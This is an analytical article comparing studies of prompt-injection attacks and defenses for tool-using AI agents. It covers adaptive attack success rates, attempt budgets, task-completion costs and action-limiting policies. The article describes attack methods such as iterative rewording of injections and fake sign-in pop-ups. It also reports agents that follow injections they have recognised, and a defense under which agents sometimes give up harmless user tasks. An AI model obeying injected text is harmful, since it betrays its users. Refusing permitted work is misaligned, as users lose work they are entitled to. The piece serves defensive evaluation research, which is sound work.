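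In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported attacks on twelve defenses for language models. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the results for prompt injection against agents that use tools.

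| How the defense works | Defense | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a second, hidden check | MELON | 95% |

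Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defenses, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The MELON result helps separate the effect of searching from the effect of knowing the defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs. An automated search given no information about this check still succeeded 76% of the time, because it could try texts on the defended agent and keep what worked. Full knowledge of the defense raised the rate to 95%, a gain of 19 points, which is much less than the search achieved without it.

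Even these rates may be too low. The researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The researchers checked all successful attacks by hand because an optimizer can find inputs that score well without being real attacks. In one case, it got high scores by repeating a string.

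The study shows that these defenses can fail, but not how much computing power an attacker needs to make them fail, because its attackers had plenty. The researchers also warn against ranking the defenses by these rates, which come from different benchmarks.

### How far searching goes without a defense

*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) shows how much an attacker can gain by searching for a working injection when there is no input defense. Most of its injections come from real websites. The researchers tried each original text on seven agents, and when it failed, they let language models revise it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts per task. The table below shows five of the seven agents. Its last two columns split the revised attacks into those that make the agent change something, such as a file or a message, and those that only change its answer.

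| Agent | Original text | After revision | Changes something | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

Across all seven agents, attack success rose from 0.49–4.00% with the original texts to 30.66–95.41% with the revised ones. This increase doesn't measure an adaptive gap for a defense, because the agents had no filter for the attacks to adapt to. Suppose someone puts a filter in front of Kimi K2 and finds that success rises from 0.5% with the original texts to 80% with the revised ones. The filter would still have prevented some of the revised attacks, because success against the undefended agent rose from 0.59% to 95.41%. As with pixel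 attacks, the undefended baseline needs as long a search as the defended agent.

The static rates are also a poor way to rank the agents. Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the original texts but was about three times as vulnerable against the revised ones.

### Attempts as the budget

Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel budget, because changing one word can alter a sentence's meaning more than a complete rewrite does. Limits on length or placement help define a test, but they don't measure the attacker's effort. The number of attempts is a better budget, and evaluators should report it with every success rate.

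Readers can't work out the effect of more attempts from the success rate of the first. If every attempt had the same independent chance s of success, the share of tasks that fall within n attempts would be

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With the rates for the original texts and 64 attempts, the formula gives 73% for Sonnet 5, 27% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Kimi K2. The measured rates were 31%, 65% and 95%. Tasks differ in difficulty, and each revision builds on the last failure, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate. Evaluators should instead plot the success rate against the number of attempts, as they plot return against the pixel budget for a control agent.

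The information an attacker gets from each attempt also matters. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) allowed only ten rounds, but the attacker knew how the defense worked and received the defense's explanations or the agent's responses. The attacks are pop-ups with ordinary requests, such as to sign in again, and their buttons lead to a page or file the attacker controls.

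The benchmark records three degrees of success: whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, whether it interacts with the page, and whether it completes the harmful action, which is the strictest measure. Adaptive attacks got agents that work from screenshots to complete the harmful action 91.87% of the time on average across ten defense setups, and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields 91.99% of the time across eleven setups. Against SnapGuard, a detector that examines the screenshot and the wording in it, success rose from 15.9% to 80.6%.

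The attackers' budgets differed widely across the four main studies. The last, by He and colleagues, compares seven existing defenses with a new one.

| Study | Attempts | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | 32 sessions of five rounds per case, in one of its attacks | near zero for most | above 90% for most |
| *BrowseSafe++* | up to 64 per task | 0.49–4.00% | 30.66–95.41% |
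| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | up to 10 rounds | 15.9% (SnapGuard) | 80.6% (SnapGuard) |
| He and colleagues | differs between six attacks | 21.7% | 41.8% |

### When adaptation changes little

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, first tested existing defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each defense, they took the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack. The average success rate across defenses was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 points higher for the adaptive attacks.

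They then trained the agent to check, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. Another model generated the training attacks and was rewarded both for succeeding and for finding new strategies. With the resulting defense, RETA, attack success on Qwen3-4B averaged 2.90% over five static attacks and 2.92% over six adaptive ones.

This result is promising, but there are reasons to doubt the strength of the attacks. The adaptive tests used 40 cases, chosen because at least one of six simple static attacks had worked on the undefended model, so an attacker who tried all six would have succeeded in every case. The adaptive attacks had an average success rate of only 32.1% on the same undefended model, and the genetic search, which was the most successful against RETA, reached 57.5%.

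Two other results point the same way. Average success against Spotlighting fell slightly, from 29.1% with static attacks to 28.3% with adaptive ones, and against Prompt Sandwiching it fell from 17.1% to 16.3%. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports success rates above 95% against both defenses. The models differ, and a small model may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's, but a weak search is probably at least part of the explanation.

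The choice of cases also inflates the gap of about 20 points for the existing defenses, because the static figure covers all 420 cases and the adaptive figure covers only the 40 vulnerable ones. The weak attacks have the opposite effect. He and colleagues explain that running every adaptive attack on all 420 cases would have taken too many resources. They could easily have corrected for the mismatch in cases by also reporting the static rates on the same 40.

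Adapting the attacks also made little difference in tests of three other defenses. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads the text. AttriGuard checks whether a tool call comes from the user's request or from outside text. Progent allows only tool calls that fit a written policy. In one comparison, attack success even fell, from 4.2% to 2.6%.

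Since informed attackers could have reused the static attack, the 4.2% is the better estimate, and it is still low. Whether it would stay low under a stronger search depends partly on the kind of defense. PromptArmor is an input filter, and *The Attacker Moves Second* lists its evaluation among those that typically apply generic attack algorithms without fitting them to the defense. PromptArmor's small change is therefore weak evidence. For Progent, we would expect a small change if the defense works, because rewording an injection doesn't change which tool calls the policy allows. A convincing test would give the attacker the policy and search for harmful tool calls that it allows.

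### Whether the user's task still gets done

An agent that refuses to do anything will have a low attack success rate, so an evaluation should also measure how often the agent completes the user's task. He et al. report both measurements. The table gives their averages for static attacks on Qwen3-4B, with a recovery score computed from the user tasks the agent completed.

| Defense | Attack success | User tasks done, attacked | User tasks done, clean | Recovery score |
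|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | −1.09 |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | −0.61 |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% | −0.39 |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% | 0.80 |
| RETA | 2.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 0.84 |

PIGuard cut attack success by nine tenths, and it didn't lower performance on clean tasks. But when there was an attack, users got less done with PIGuard than with no defense at all. A likely reason is that discarding a suspicious tool output also discards the data that the user's task needs. Neither the attack success rate nor the clean cost reveals this. (The scores are rough because the clean figures cover 97 tasks and the attacked figures cover 420 combinations of task and injection.)

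PIGuard can still be a good choice despite a negative score, because a failed task may do much less harm than a theft. The operator has to weigh the two.

RETA's advantage also depends on how the operator weighs blocking attacks against completing tasks. Under adaptive attack, RETA had a lower attack success rate than MetaSecAlign (2.92% compared with 12.5%), but its agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks (55.8% compared with 69.2%). According to He and colleagues, the agent sometimes treated harmless data as unsafe and gave up on the user's task. In other failures, it recognized the injection in its written reasoning but followed it anyway.

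*BrowseSafe++* reports that in 74.15% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. So a model's ability to detect attacks is a poor guide to whether it will resist them as an agent.

### Limits on what an agent may do

An input filter has to recognize harmful text in any wording, and the attacker can keep rewording it. A defense can instead limit the agent's actions. Before the agent reads any untrusted material, the operator fixes a set P of permitted actions, and ordinary software blocks all others. Let H be the set of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. If P and H have no action in common, the attack fails whatever text the agent reads and however many times the attacker tries.

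An assistant that summarizes web pages and has no tool for sending email can't email the user's files to anyone, however many times an attacker rewrites the injection. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate in a test, because it doesn't depend on how well the tester searched for attacks.

A limit can also use information that a filter lacks. In the pop-up attacks, the harmful address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a detector that examines only the screenshot can't tell a real sign-in request from a false one. A rule that the browser may open only approved addresses would block both the page and the download, however convincing the pop-up looked.

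Some checks on actions lack this property. The same benchmark includes DeAction, a guard in which a model judges each proposed action using the screenshot, the user's task and the history so far. The attacker controls part of that screenshot, so the attacker can try to mislead the guard too. The same risk arises if a language model writes the policy after reading untrusted text.

P and H usually overlap, which is the harder problem. A shopping agent must be able to buy products, and buying the attacker's product is a permitted kind of action. An email assistant may need to write to new addresses, one of which could be the attacker's. The operator can narrow the overlap with a spending cap or a request for confirmation, but each restriction also blocks some legitimate work.

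Limits on actions don't prevent false answers either. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that only changed the agent's answer made up roughly 70% of the tasks, and they succeeded more often than the other attacks against every agent in the table. If a perfect limit had stopped all the attacks that changed anything else, the overall success rate would have fallen only from 31% to about 28% against Sonnet 5, and from 65% to about 57% against GPT-5.5. The remaining attacks might be less harmful, but a user who acts on a false answer can still lose money.

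CaMeL and IPIGuard take the idea further by planning the agent's steps before it reads untrusted data, so that the data can't change the plan. He et al. left both out of their comparison because they think current benchmarks can't test such systems fairly. In some tasks, a plan made in advance leaves nothing for the injection to influence, so the defense trivially gets a perfect score. In others, such as when a user asks an agent to follow the steps in an email, the defense can't plan properly because the information it needs is in the untrusted data.

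The argument for limits is strong in principle, but no one has yet shown how much useful work an agent can do under limits tight enough to matter. Measuring this requires tasks in which the agent has to act on untrusted data, and an attacker who knows the policy and looks for harmful actions it allows. The software that enforces the policy also needs testing, since a bug in it would break the guarantee.

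Robots can also have limits of this kind, such as a cap on an arm's speed or a boundary around its workspace, that apply no matter what the camera shows. But these limits don't restore any of the lost performance, so a robot that fails its task safely would have a recovery score of zero. The benefit would appear only in a separate measure of harm, such as the number of collisions.
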